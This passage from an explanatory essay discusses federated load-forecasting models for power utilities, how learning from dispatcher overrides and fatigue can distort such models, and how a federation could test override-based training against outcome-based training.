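The local model's predictions are perfect on ordinary hot days but dangerously low in the heatwave. The utility's own records contain no such heatwave, so if it tuned $\lambda$ on them, it would choose 0. The utility could instead use a larger $\lambda$ on days that differ greatly from its records.

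More complex methods can adjust more than one coefficient. *Electrical Load Forecasting Over Multihop Smart Metering Networks With Federated Learning* uses meta-learning, which generally means training a common starting model that each client can quickly adapt. The method forecast load better than existing approaches in simulations that involved no operators. But the more the clients' models differ, the less one utility's correction helps the others, and each utility has to test its own version.

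### Does feedback steadily improve the model?

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* expects operators to refine AI continuously through joint learning, but says feedback cycles for GridOptions still need research. There are several reasons to doubt that improvement would be steady.

A tool that learns from overrides can stop proposing useful actions because dispatchers reject them out of habit. Suppose a substation split would help in 60 of 100 cases, but dispatchers reject it in 70 because they are not used to it. A tool that drops any action rejected more than half the time would stop proposing the split. The override rate would then fall, which could look like progress, but dispatchers would get no practice with the split and the tool would collect no new evidence in its favour.

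Fatigue makes the logged data less reliable because the log doesn't show whether a dispatcher rejected a proposal out of tiredness or after considering it. Late in a night shift, a dispatcher may accept proposals without checking them or reject a repeated alert without reading it. Singh and colleagues cite reviews in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, and other research that links alert fatigue to workload and repeated exposure.

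Errors can also spread to other utilities. If the correction from 25 to 10 was a mistake, averaging still lowers every utility's coefficient to 23.5. This dilution limits the damage from one utility's mistake, but it doesn't help if dispatchers at all the utilities share the same bad habit.

A federation could test the claim by training two versions of the model, one that learns from overrides and one that learns only from measured loads and replayed outcomes. It would then compare them on later days at each utility, including days without overrides. If the version trained on overrides did worse in any region, that region's utility could keep or roll back to the earlier model. There appears to be no published test of this kind for a federated grid model.
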